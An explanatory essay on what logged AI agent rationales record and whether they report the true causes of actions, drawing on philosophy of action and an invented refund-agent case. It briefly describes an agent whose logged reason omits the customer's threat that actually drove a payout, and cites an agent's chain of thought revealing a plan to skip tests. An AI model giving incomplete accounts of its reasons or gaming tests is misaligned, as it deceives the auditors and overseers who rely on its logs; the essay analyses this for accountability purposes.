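# Logged Agent Rationales: Reasons, Causes and Accountability

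## What an agent's log records, and what asking why can mean

A logged agent rationale is a text in an AI agent's log in which the agent states why it did something or why it is about to do it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines AI agents as systems that accomplish tasks by interacting autonomously with the world. Most agents today combine a language model, which reads and writes text, with ordinary software called scaffolding. To act, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool, such as a browser or a payment system, and gives the values to use. The scaffolding executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then continues. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, counted a product as an agent only if it could reliably make at least three tool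 calls on its own, choose its tools, and change things on a computer as well as read them.

An agent of this kind can pay out money or delete files unsupervised. Anyone who later wants to know why it did so will naturally look at the rationale in the log. But "why" can mean several different questions, and a rationale that answers one well may be useless for another.

In an invented case, a shop uses an agent to handle complaints. A customer reports a defect in a £1,200 purchase, asks for a refund, and says they will leave a bad review if the shop refuses. The agent looks up the order, approves the refund, and records as its rationale that the customer reported a defect and that the request came within the 30 days the shop's rule allows. Both statements are correct, but the rationale does not mention the review.

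### Who writes what, and when

The shop's records of this refund could include five kinds of text.

| Record | Who or what writes it | When | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | The scaffolding | Around each action | The customer's message, the order look-up and its result, the refund call and its amount |
| Reasoning trace (chain of thought) | The model | Before it acts or answers | Working text about the message, the order and the rule |
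| Declared reason | The model, in a field that the tool's designer requires | Together with the action | "Defect reported, within 30 days" |
| After-the-fact explanation | Usually the same model, because someone asked | Once the action is over | A reply to a manager who queries the refund |
| Provider's summary | A second model, run by the company that supplies the first | After the reasoning it condenses | A few sentences about the working text |

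Only the action log comes from outside the models. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), which sets out design patterns for agent software, describes code that wraps every action and writes one log entry before it, one after it, and one if it fails. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists what such a log should cover: tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals, and task handoffs between agents. Even a log that covers all of these may lack details an auditor needs. If it shows that the agent called a database but omits both the query and the data that came back, nobody can reconstruct what happened.

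Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant log entry holds, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent kept the rule, however many events the log contains. If the shop's log omits the date of purchase, for example, the only evidence on file that the request fell within 30 days is the agent's own statement. Someone may also alter a log afterwards. Of the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed, only two protected the record against undetected changes.

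The texts that models write are harder to classify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log reasoning traces alongside inputs, tool calls and outcomes, and says the traces should cover rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. Influence is causal, so this guidance assumes that a trace reports what caused the agent's decisions. Whether it does is a question for experiment. Zhu and Wang (2026) are less optimistic about declared reasons. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, they observe that tool-using agents commonly attach free-form rationales to their calls, and warn that such a rationale does not authorise the call and is not reliable introspection.

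Often the shop will never see the reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, documentation for developers who build on Claude models, no setting returns the raw text. A developer can ask for a summary, which a different model writes and the reasoning model never receives. By default, the newest Claude models return an empty field and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the developer's software passes back but cannot read. Google's *Gemini thinking*, the equivalent page for its models, describes a similar default, in which developers get only the final output unless they turn on summaries. A shop that stores everything it receives may therefore have only another model's summary of the reasoning, or no readable record of it.

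Some Claude models also write progress updates, short notes on what the model has just found and what it will do next. These appear immediately before a tool call, where a reader would expect reasoning, but the model writes them for the person watching. Anthropic warns that progress updates and reasoning look the same in the output when summaries are switched on. Someone reading the refund log could easily mistake a progress update for the reasoning behind the decision.

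Products differ widely in how much of this they show. The index by Staufer and colleagues describes the market at the end of 2025 from public information. Of its 30 agents, 10 displayed detailed action traces with visible reasoning, 6 showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces, and 12 offered either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user hit a rate limit.

### What a written reason is able to affect

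The time at which a model writes a text matters because of how language models produce text. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. After each token it takes the whole text so far, its own latest token included, as the input from which it computes the next. Write *c* for everything the refund agent has in front of it at the start (its instructions, the customer's message, the order data), *r* for its reasoning trace, *a* for the action and *e* for an explanation it gives afterwards. The probability of the whole sequence is then a product:

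P(r, a, e | c) = P(r | c) × P(a | c, r) × P(e | c, r, a)

The middle factor concerns the refund. It includes the reasoning trace, so different reasoning could have led to a different action. It doesn't include the explanation, because the agent gives that to the manager the next morning, after the money has gone. The explanation can only affect what comes later, such as the next refund if the text is still in the model's input by then. A provider's summary appears in none of the factors, since the acting model never receives it as input.

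The trace can affect the action, but it may not have done so, because P(a | c, r) might be the same for every *r*. For example, an agent might approve any refund once a customer threatens to leave a bad review, regardless of what it has just written, and its trace would still look exactly like deliberation.

The same mechanism operates during longer tasks. When a Claude model pauses mid-response to call a tool, the developer's software must return the earlier reasoning, complete and unmodified, with the tool's result so that the model can continue from it. Most current Claude models also keep reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation in their input, but some older ones drop it. So whether the reasoning behind one refund can affect another refund later in the same conversation depends on which model the shop uses.

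A declared reason is written partway through the tool call it explains. In Anthropic's format, a call begins with the tool's name, followed by the values of its fields, so a model filling in a "reason" field in a call to the refund tool has already named that tool. The reason can still affect later fields, such as the amount, but not the choice of tool, although it may repeat earlier reasoning that did. A designer who wants the reason to be able to influence that choice has to ask for it before the call begins.

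### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

People wanted computers' decisions explained before computers wrote rationales. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) tell the story of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. When she asks why, the bank describes how programmers trained the network on millions of old credit cases, then offers to let her watch the calculation pass through its layers. Neither helps, because Lucie wants to know what in her history counted against her. It might have been her low income, the late card payments in her early twenties, or perhaps the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank cannot tell her. The shop's agent does give the sort of answer Lucie wanted, in ordinary words and about the customer's own case. Philosophers have a vocabulary for discussing what such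 an answer is worth.

The current revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason by the questions they answer. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which the agent acted. An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why the action happened.

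Othello shows how these kinds of reason can differ. He kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. She is not, and infidelity would hardly have been a normative reason to kill her anyway, so there is no normative reason for the killing. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, since that is what he has in mind when he acts. The fact that he *believes* her unfaithful explains the killing. His jealousy also explains it, but he does not weigh his jealousy in favour of killing her. Explanatory reasons can therefore include facts that never enter the agent's deliberation.

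Othello's motivating reason was false. An agent can also act for the wrong reason when good reasons support the action. An earlier revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. But the government may introduce it because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. This motive doesn't weaken the case for the tax, but anyone who gave reducing child obesity as the government's reason would be wrong.

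The refund may be like the tax, in that the defect and the 30-day rule favour paying but the agent paid because of the threat. Whether the threat is also a normative reason depends on whose norms one applies. The refund policy gives it no weight, while a sales manager might see some value in avoiding a bad review. Either way, an agent can have two reasons and act on only one of them. Donald Davidson's 1963 argument that reasons are causes builds on this possibility. Motivating reasons also presuppose something that can act in the light of a consideration, and it is an open question whether a language model can. The other two kinds of reason do not presuppose this, because a refund can be warranted and have an explanation whatever approved it.

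### Justification, cause or sign

The two sentences in the refund log might be a justification of the refund, a cause of it, a sign of how the agent behaves, or more than one of these.

As a justification, the rationale offers normative reasons. An auditor needs only the order records and the shop's policy to check whether the customer reported a defect, whether the request came within 30 days, and whether the policy grants a refund on those grounds. The result would be the same if the agent had decided at random and a clerk had typed the two sentences the next morning. *Follow the Norm (2026)*, a paper on auditing the rationales of AI models, accepts this consequence and holds that an auditor can judge even a rationale written after the event.

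Calling the rationale a cause of the refund can mean two things, which people easily confuse. It can mean that the *text* made a difference, so that the model might have refused if it had written something else before acting. It can also mean that the *considerations* in the text made a difference, so that the model would have refused if there had been no defect or if the request had come on day 43. The considerations can make a difference even if the text doesn't, because the model may respond to the defect and the date in its internal computation without relying on what it wrote. Or the threat might have led the model to write a trace in the customer's favour, citing the defect and the rule, and that trace might then have led to the approval. The text would be a real cause of the refund, but it would be misleading because it omits the threat. To find out what made the difference, someone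 has to intervene, for example by running the same message with the threat removed and then with the defect removed.

A sign only needs to accompany some kind of behaviour reliably. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, it is typical to have one AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them, so that harm can be stopped before it happens. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat by skipping the tests its code was meant to pass. Such text is useful to a monitor whether it caused the cheating or only accompanied it. A sign also need not be a reason. If the shop found that its agent writes unusually long rationales whenever a customer has made a threat, length would be a useful sign of pressure, although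 it would not be a reason to give a refund.

A rationale can also cause an action without justifying it. Suppose the agent misreads the date, writes that the request came on day 28 when it came on day 43, and approves the refund because of that sentence. The log would then accurately record what led to the refund, but the refund would still break the rule. Like Othello, the agent would have acted on something false.

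Which of the three a reader needs depends on what the shop has to answer for. Accountability here means a duty to answer to a body that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences, a sense that the public administration scholar Mark Bovens made standard. For the refund, that body might be the shop's auditors, a consumer regulator or a court. An auditor can use the order records and the policy to settle whether the customer was entitled to the £1,200. But a manager can't use those documents, or the two correct sentences in the log, to find out whether customers can get money out of the agent by threatening it with bad reviews.

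## The argument that reasons are causes

The customer gave the refund agent two possible reasons to pay, a defect and a threat, but only the defect appears in the log. Philosophers of action have long argued about what makes a reason the one someone acted on, rather than just one they had. According to causalism, a reason explains an action only if it was among the action's causes. Most philosophers of action rejected causalism before Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", and largely because of that paper, most now accept some version of it.

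### The view before 1963

Candlish and Damnjanovic, in *Reasons, actions, and the will*, report that many of Davidson's contemporaries denied that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" cites Gilbert's decision as a cause of his kneeling. This consensus was fairly new. Alvarez (2013), in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, notes that the standard view since Descartes had been that an act of will causes the body to move. The main opponents of that view were Gilbert Ryle, Ludwig Wittgenstein and Wittgenstein's followers, including Elizabeth Anscombe.

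Wittgensteinian anti-causalists thought that a reason shows what an action is. *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism* (Queloz, 2018) retells a case from one of Wittgenstein's lectures. Wittgenstein is walking along a river with a student called Taylor, who suddenly stretches out an arm and pushes him in. Taylor may have subconsciously hated him, or may have been pointing at something. To decide, we would ask whether there was a church steeple in view, whether Taylor had ever seemed unfriendly, and whether Taylor is usually truthful. We would not look for what made the arm move. Once we know that Taylor was pointing out the steeple, we understand the movement because we know which action it was part of.

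Anscombe added that people normally know what they are doing intentionally, and why, without observing themselves. She called this "practical knowledge". Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, explains that it also differs from ordinary knowledge in what counts as a mistake. If I write a different word from the one I think I am writing, the mistake is in my writing and not in my judgement. A. I. Melden, another of Davidson's targets, held that causal explanations were "wholly irrelevant to the understanding we seek" of human action.

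These philosophers would say that a sentence in a log gives the agent's reason if it shows what kind of action the refund was. "Defect reported, within 30 days" would show this if the surrounding facts confirmed that the agent was applying the shop's policy rather than buying off a complainer.

### What Davidson counted as a reason

Davidson started from what he called a primary reason, which has two parts. One is a pro attitude, such as a want, a value or a sense of duty, towards actions with a certain property. The other is a belief that the action, under a particular description, has that property. In conversation we usually mention only one. Someone who explains flipping a switch by saying "I wanted some light" leaves out the belief that flipping it would provide light.

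The phrase "under a particular description" is needed for cases like this one from Davidson's paper. A man comes home and flips a switch, which turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without his knowing it, alerts a burglar. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man turned on the light intentionally, but he didn't alert the burglar intentionally. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, attributes the difference to the man's attitudes, since he wanted the light on and knew that the switch would do it, but neither wanted to alert a burglar nor knew that he would.

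The refund also has several descriptions. With a single tool call, the agent approved a claim, took £1,200 from the shop's account and rewarded a threat. If it was only applying the policy, it rewarded the threat without intending to, just as the man alerted the burglar. An investigator who asks why the agent gave in to a threat has already chosen one description of the action, and the agent may have had no reason for the action under that description.

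Davidson's primary reasons are states of mind, but the log records a defect and a date. Jonathan Dancy objected that a reason for acting must be something that could favour the action. The defect favours a refund, but the agent's belief in it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that some of this dispute is only apparent, because Davidson's belief and desire are explanatory reasons and Dancy is talking about motivating ones. On that reading, the log contains a consideration, and anyone who wants a Davidsonian explanation has to add that the agent believed there was a defect and was in favour of refunding defective goods.

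### One action, two reasons

As Kietzmann points out, many of Davidson's opponents could have accepted all this. They rejected his next claim, that the primary reason for an action is its cause. He argues for it as follows.

1. A person can have two reasons that would each justify an action, perform the action, and act on only one of them.
2. Since both reasons justify the action, justification cannot determine which one the person acted on.
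3. There is nevertheless a difference, because "she did it because of this" can be true of one reason and false of the other.
4. The best account of the difference is that one reason caused the action and the other did not.
5. So explaining an action by the agent's reason is a kind of causal explanation.

A person can have a reason to do something but do it for a different reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* gives the example of someone who turns on the television only because she is lonely and wants company, although her favourite programme is on too. Davidson made the same point about a man who exercises, wants to lose weight and thinks that exercise will help, but who could still be exercising for some other reason. Davidson thought that we can get from "he exercised *and* he wanted to lose weight" to "he exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight"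 only by adding that the want was a cause.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Davidson defended it on the ground that he knew of no other satisfactory account of the "because", and he said that his argument held only in the absence of one. Philosophers therefore call the task of finding one "Davidson's challenge" to non-causalists. William Child, a later causalist, argues that the challenge would remain even if nobody ever had two equally good reasons. In a passage quoted in the blog post *why reasons aren't causes* (2009), Child points out that a person's attitudes may make an action rational without explaining why the person performed it.

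Alvarez distinguishes two meanings of the slogan "reasons are causes". The weaker claim is that explanations by reasons are causal explanations. The stronger is that the reason itself is a mental event or state that causes the action. Kietzmann reads Davidson as defending the weaker claim. We can causally explain why a lump of sugar dissolves by citing its solubility, even though solubility is not an event. Similarly, a want can help explain an action while some event, such as the onset of a belief, causes it.

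For a causalist, then, the sentence in the log gives the agent's reason only if the agent accepted what the sentence states and accepting it helped cause the refund. The sentence itself need not have caused anything, so an explanation written after the refund could also meet this condition.

### Objections to causalism and Davidson's replies

Melden relied mainly on the logical connection argument. It starts from David Hume's principle that a cause and its effect are distinct, so nobody could work out one just by thinking about the other. But we can't say what the wish to turn on the light is without mentioning turning on the light, and often we can only tell that someone had such a wish from what they did. The connection between reason and action therefore seems to be logical, and so not causal.

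Davidson replied that logical connections hold between descriptions of events, while causal connections hold between the events themselves. If A caused B, we can describe A as "the cause of B". The sentence "The cause of B caused B" is then true by logic alone, yet A still caused B. Speaks gives another of Davidson's examples, in which we describe a patient's pain as the event that the dentist's drilling caused. The pain and the drilling are still two events.

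The reply defeats Melden's version of the argument, but *Functional Explanations* (2014) points to a remaining difficulty. An event we can describe as someone's having a reason may cause what they do, even though that description may be irrelevant to how it does so. It is then hard to see how their having that *particular* reason counts as the cause. Causalists need the content of the reason to matter, and Davidson's distinction between events and descriptions does not by itself show that it does.

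Another once-common objection, according to Murray (1995) in *Is Davidson's Theory of Action Consistent?*, was that causes and effects fall under laws, whereas reasons and actions do not. Davidson agreed that no strict laws link reasons with actions. The best we have are truisms, such as that a man who wants to eat an acorn omelette generally will if he has the opportunity and no other desire overrides this one. Before applying a law about bodies falling in a vacuum, we can check whether its conditions hold, but we may learn that the man had a stronger desire only when he orders something else.

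Davidson again answered by distinguishing events from their descriptions. If one event causes another, some law covers them under *some* description, which may be neurological, chemical or physical. So we can know that a person's reason caused their action without knowing any law about it. He later built this idea into a theory of mind called anomalous monism. It holds that mental events have physical causes and effects, that all causes and effects fall under strict laws, and that no strict laws cover events described in mental terms. Davidson concluded that every mental event must also have a physical description, and so must be a physical event, even though no law translates one kind of description into the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he accepted the link between causation and strict laws on faith. In the refund case, a causalist can therefore say that the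 defect led the agent to pay without claiming that the agent pays whenever there is a defect.

Anscombe's point about self-knowledge raises another objection. We usually learn about causes from observation, but people can say why they are doing something without observing anything. If their reasons are causes, it is unclear how they could know them this way. Davidson admitted that people are sometimes wrong about their reasons and usually have no evidence for what they say about them. He replied that we can sometimes be persuaded of a causal connection without direct inductive evidence, so people might still know the causes of their actions without observation. As Speaks observes, this shows at most that knowing a reason without observation is compatible with its being a cause. It doesn't explain how anyone comes by such knowledge.

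Davidson later attacked the idea of practical knowledge itself. In his example, a man presses hard on his pen, hoping to make ten legible carbon copies. He doesn't know whether he is succeeding, but if he is, he is making ten copies intentionally. Kietzmann considers this a marginal case and, following Michael Thompson, adds that a person can truly be making ten copies even while his first attempt fails, if he can try again. Even if Anscombe was right about people, it would not follow that a language model has the same knowledge of its own reasons. On the causalist view, what an agent writes about its reasons is a claim about causes, and a reader needs grounds for trusting it.

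### Hieronymi: settling the question

In *Reasons for Action*, Pamela Hieronymi (2011) agrees with Davidson that an explanation of an action has to say what actually happened, and that listing what favoured the action from the agent's point of view is not enough. She tries to meet this demand without deciding whether reasons are causes. But she thinks Davidson's account leaves out the agent. He puts the justifying considerations inside mental states and lets those states cause the action, which does not yet show that the agent treated the considerations as reasons. Davidson himself came to see that a belief and a desire can cause the behaviour they favour in the wrong way, without the agent choosing it.

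On Hieronymi's account, a reason is a consideration that bears on a question, or that someone takes to bear on it. An agent acts for a reason when she takes some consideration to settle the question whether to act, thereby intends to act, and carries out that intention. Suppose that Erin leaves a room because the meeting is over. The explanation of her departure is the whole fact that she took the end of the meeting to settle whether to leave, so intended to leave, and left. The account also works if she was mistaken and the meeting wasn't over. Its end then can't explain why she left, but the fact that she took it to be over can still be part of the explanation.

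To give the agent's reason, a sentence in the log would therefore have to state what settled whether to pay. The sentence could be false, for example if the agent had misread the date, and still give the agent's reason. But it could not state something the agent merely noted while deciding. If the reasoning trace mentioned the defect, the date and the threat before the agent approved the refund, that would not show which of them settled the matter.

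Hieronymi's account makes the distinction Davidson asked for: an available reason is one that bears on the question, and the reason acted on is one that the agent took to settle it. She acknowledges that she does not explain what this "taking" consists in. She compares her account to saying that Erin won a match because she earned more points than her opponent. That explanation may tell us little, but any fuller one must fit its form. Since a fuller explanation could be causal, Hieronymi's account is compatible with causalism and cannot show that we can do without it.

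### Sehon: what the action was for

Scott Sehon, a non-causalist, holds that we explain actions by their goals. In a teleological explanation, we say that someone did one thing in order to achieve another, and Sehon denies that this is shorthand for a claim about causes. The idea fits much ordinary usage. When we ask why a neighbour is digging up the lawn, "to plant potatoes" is a complete answer, and we don't need a theory of what goes on in their head to understand it.

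To give the agent's reason, the log would have to include the goal of the refund. "Defect reported, within 30 days" includes no goal, so a reader has to infer one. The entry shows why a refund was a suitable means if the goal was to apply the policy, but it is irrelevant if the goal was to avoid a bad review.

Sehon responds to Davidson's challenge by asking what the agent would have done in other circumstances. If the agent's goal is to apply the policy, we would expect it also to pay polite customers whose goods have the same defect, and to refuse threatening customers whose goods are sound. If its goal is to avoid bad reviews, we would expect it to pay threatening customers whatever the state of their goods. An agent's account of itself could fail this test even if it is fluent.

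But a causalist would run the same test. If the payments come and go with the threats, the natural explanation is that the threats are causing them. *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism*, which discusses an earlier theory by George Wilson, raises a related problem. Davidson could accept that people act "in order to" achieve things and then analyse the phrase in terms of causation by beliefs and desires, so Sehon needs a reason to resist that analysis. According to Stoutland's *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, Sehon argues that if our everyday explanations of people were causal, they would be reducible to physical science, which they are not. But Davidson designed anomalous monism to allow causation without such a reduction. Stoutland, who does not follow Davidson, thinks that many everyday explanations are causal in a different sense from those of physics.

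In *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, Löhrer (2006) calls the dispute a stalemate in which teleologists have difficulty with counterfactual situations and causalists cannot say in causal terms when a cause has worked in the wrong way.

### Tanney: putting the action in context

Julia Tanney rejects the demand behind Davidson's challenge. In *Why Reasons May Not be Causes* (1995), she argues that when Davidson felt a justification left something out, he wanted a determinate relation between the reason and the action, and that this is too much to ask of an explanation by reasons. In a later paper, *Reasons as non-causal, context-placing explanations*, she defends the Wittgensteinian idea that such explanations make sense of an action by placing it in a context, not by referring to causally related items inside the person.

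The blog post defends a similar position with an example that challenges premise 2. George would like to get fitter, and he hopes to bump into Georgina, whom he fancies. Both are reasons to go for a walk, but he goes only because of Georgina. He also has an essay to write, which matters more to him than getting fit but less than meeting Georgina. Given these priorities, getting fit does not justify the walk. The two reasons looked equally good only because we knew too little about him. We can therefore explain why he went only because of Georgina without supposing that one desire caused the walk and the other did not.

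On this view, the sentence in the log would have to put the refund in a context where paying it made sense for this agent. A reader would check the sentence against the agent's instructions and its handling of other complaints, without looking inside the model. If the agent regularly refused refunds to customers who made threats but whose goods were sound, the defect would stand out as its reason for paying, just as Georgina stands out as George's.

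But George is an easy case, because the essay outweighs one of his reasons. If either reason would have been enough to get him out of the house, we cannot tell from his priorities which one he acted on. Tanney can say that there may be no determinate answer, and Wittgenstein allowed that two different explanations of an action might both be correct. That is plausible for a walk, but less satisfying for a manager who wants to know whether threats played any part in a payment. Tanney's case against causes may also be narrower than it looks. A review of her later book, *Julia Tanney, Rules, Reasons, and Self-Knowledge*, objects that part of her argument may depend on assuming that causation requires exceptionless laws.

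### Can non-causalists tell the two reasons apart?

Queloz divides Davidson's challenge into two questions: how we find out which reason someone acted on, and what makes it true that they acted on it.

Non-causalists have a good answer to how we find out which reason an agent acted on. They look at what the agent said at the time and later, which reasons have moved the agent before, and what would be in character. They can even reject a rationale that the agent gives in good faith. Kietzmann imagines that Adrian gives money to his friend Betty and sincerely believes he is doing it to help her, when he really wants to appear generous. Relying on Anscombe's practical knowledge would give the wrong reason here, because Adrian takes himself to be helping Betty. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright would let observers contradict Adrian if another explanation fits better with his character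 and the rest of his life.

Causalists identify the reasons people act on in much the same way. Kietzmann argues that Davidson, in describing how we interpret other people, also looks for the most coherent account of what they think and do, and only afterwards calls the reason he has found a cause. Hutto (1999), in *A cause for concern*, likewise argues that calling reasons causes does nothing to explain how we determine which ones people act on.

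Causes may still be relevant to what makes the answer true. Child compares the case to birdsong. We can tell a garden warbler's song from a blackcap's by its pitch and how sustained it is, without mentioning causes, but the difference we detect is still between songs that different birds produced. Queloz replies that this shows only that the causal view is possible. He is more impressed by the simpler argument that an explanation by reasons tells us why something happened, which only a causal explanation can do. His compromise is that considerations such as the defect are not causes, but the fact that someone believes or wants something can be part of a causal explanation, just as a driver's drunkenness can help explain a crash.

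The two sides disagree most clearly about a single action that is out of character. Suppose the shop's agent has handled a thousand complaints strictly by the policy, but in this one case the threat led it to pay a customer who also had a valid claim. The best interpretation of its record is that it applied the policy again. For von Wright, the reason acted on is whichever one the best interpretation identifies, so the log would be correct, whereas a causalist would consider it wrong however well it fitted the record. If the shop could rerun the complaint without the threat, and the agent refused to pay, Sehon could treat the refusal as evidence about its goal and would probably come to agree with the causalist. Without such a test, a causalist can still doubt the rationale, but a non-causalist who goes by fit has to accept it.

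## Acting on a reason, and whether an AI agent can

Suppose the manager reruns the complaint without the defect and the agent refuses to pay. The defect evidently made a difference, and on Davidson's 1963 account that is most of what is needed to show that it was the agent's reason. But a reason can cause the action it favours without being the reason the person acted on. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and something very similar can happen when a model's rationale affects its actions.

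### The climber and the wild pigs

Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) reprints the 1973 paper in which he raised the problem against his own theory. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief favour letting go and cause him to let go, but he didn't choose to do it or do it intentionally.

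In another of Davidson's cases, which he took from Daniel Bennett, a gunman tries to shoot a man and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the man to death. Unlike the climber, the gunman did something intentionally, since he meant to fire. In *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Keil uses "basic deviance" for cases like the climber's, where things go wrong between the mental state and the movement, and "non-basic deviance" for cases like the gunman's, where they go wrong after the movement.

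Causalists have tried to say what the right kind of causing is. David Armstrong proposed that the result must come about through the steps the agent had in mind. This rules out the pig case, because the gunman's plan relied on a bullet, but it doesn't help with the climber. Even if the climber's belief and desire made him want to loosen his hold, that further desire could have unnerved him too. Keil also points out that plans are never as detailed as events, so almost everything people do turns out slightly differently from what they pictured, and most of it is still intentional.

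Alvin Goldman thought philosophers could leave it to neurophysiology to describe, one day, how wants and beliefs normally cause actions. Keil replies that there is no distinction in nature between normal and deviant chains, just as there is none in chemistry between a medicine's effects and its side effects. Someone has to decide which cases are unintentional before a scientist can look for what they have in common. Myles Brand required the mental event to cause the movement immediately, so that an attack of nerves could not come between them, but this also rules out many ordinary actions in which there is a gap between the two. John Searle required the intention to stay effective throughout, but a gunman can do nothing about a bullet once he has fired it.

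Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop looked instead at what would have happened if the agent had intended something different. In a normal action, a different intention would have led to correspondingly different behaviour. The climber fails this test because his nerves would have made him drop the other man even if he had meant to let out only an inch of rope.

Keil does not think this rescues Davidson's theory, which explains an action by one event causing another and makes no such comparisons. Davidson himself despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action to be the reasons for it. A complete account would amount to a strict law linking attitudes to actions, and he believed that no such law exists. But an investigator with a log does not need a definition of intentional action, and can use Peacocke and Bishop's comparison if they can rerun the agent.

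### When the words work but the meaning doesn't

Suppose the refund agent writes a 400-word reasoning trace that discusses the defect and the date correctly and concludes that the shop should pay. Suppose also that long traces usually preceded approvals in training, so the model now tends to approve any request once it has written more than 300 words. The trace supports the refund and also causes it, since the agent would have refused after a short trace. But it causes the refund only through its length, so 400 words about the weather would have had the same effect.

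A single word could work the same way. Suppose the model approves a refund whenever "defect" appears in its trace. It will then pay both after writing "the customer reports a defect" and after writing "the photographs show no defect". In both versions, the trace is related to the refund as the climber's thought is to his loosened grip. The trace's content supports the action, and its presence produces the action, but the content plays no part in how the action is produced.

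Deleting the trace would not expose either fault, because the agent's behaviour would change, as it would if the agent were following its reasoning. The investigator has to change the trace's content while keeping its length and vocabulary much the same, for instance by moving the request from day 28 to day 43. A later section describes experiments in which researchers edited reasoning. Passing one such test would not prove that the agent responds to what the text means. A model that reacts to "defect" unless the word "no" comes before it would handle the photographs correctly, but it might still pay after writing that the customer had caused the defect. The evidence gets stronger as more of the differences that matter under the policy are shown to affect the agent's behaviour.

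The wild pigs example also has a counterpart with an AI agent. The agent calls the refund tool, the call fails, and the error message alerts a clerk, who pays the customer by hand. An investigator could discover this because the action log would contain the failed call and the clerk's payment. But if the agent had paid because of the length of its own trace, the action log would contain nothing unusual.

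### Having good grounds and relying on them

Before paying, the agent must judge whether the claim is valid. It may have good grounds for that judgment and still base it on something else. Epistemologists study the human version of this problem as "basing", the relation between a belief and the reason the person actually holds it for. *Epistemic Reasons II* compares Bobby, who expects to meet an old friend again because a fortune cookie told him so, with Jessie, whose brain lesion has just given her some groundless beliefs. Bobby has a bad reason for his belief, but it is still his reason, whereas the lesion explains Jessie's beliefs without being her reason for them.

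The best-known test case is Keith Lehrer's from 1971, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* sets out in full. All the available evidence shows that a lawyer's client committed seven grisly murders, and everyone believes that he committed an eighth. The lawyer is superstitious and has absolute faith in the cards, so when they indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth murder, he believes it. He then goes back to the evidence, finds a complicated line of reasoning that proves the cards were right, and recognizes it as a proof. But like everyone else, he badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found, and only the cards, never the proof alone, can overcome that desire.

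Lehrer thought that the proof could nevertheless give the lawyer knowledge. If he was right, and a belief must rest on a good reason to count as knowledge, then a belief can rest on a reason that does not cause it. Goldman found the example unconvincing. He argued that if the lawyer believes his client is innocent solely because of the cards, the lawyer neither knows this nor is justified in believing it.

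Most accounts of basing are causal, and deviant chains are a problem for them too. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he spills his tea, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he saw Sylvia helped to cause the belief about his leg, but it is not his evidence for it. Kevin McCain counts only direct causes. On his account, a belief is based on a set of reasons if each of them actually and directly causes it, and if together they would sustain it with every other direct cause removed. For the refund, this suggests changing the defect and the date one at a time to see whether each affects the verdict, then removing the threat to see whether the verdict stays the same. One drawback of the account is that the conclusion of a long chain of inferences is based only on the last step, although it depends on the earlier ones.

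Ru Ye instead adds the condition that the reason must cause the belief because the person believes the reason supports it. This handles the Sylvia case, and it would also exclude an agent that approves because its trace is long, unless the agent somehow took length to be evidence of a valid claim. But anyone who applies Ye's account to a language model must accept that the model has beliefs about what supports what.

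Marshall Swain tried to side with Lehrer without giving up on causes. On his view, a belief can also rest on a reason that *would* have caused it if the actual cause had been missing. If the lawyer had believed in his client's innocence without the cards, the proof would have caused that belief, so his belief rests on the proof. Joseph Tolliver objected with the case of a student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period. She could instead have calculated the length from the period, so Swain's view seems to imply that her belief about the length rests on her belief about the period, even though she measured the length.

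On doxastic accounts, which drop the causal requirement, a belief rests on a reason if the person believes that it is a good reason for the belief, as the lawyer does with his proof. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, also lists accounts that appeal to what people would say in defence of their beliefs if asked. These views would make it easy to trust a log, because an agent that cited the defect whenever a manager asked would thereby have based its verdict on the defect.

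The case of Ezekiel shows why endorsing a reason is not enough to base a belief on it. Ezekiel believes everything his cult leader tells him, including, one day, that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Accepting this does not make his belief in God the basis of his other beliefs. A developer could put a model in much the same position by training it to cite the refund policy after every approval. Keith Korcz allows either causing or endorsement to establish basing, but he excludes Ezekiel by requiring the endorsement itself to arise from the reason and the belief it concerns. So even on an account that sides with Lehrer, it matters where the endorsement came from.

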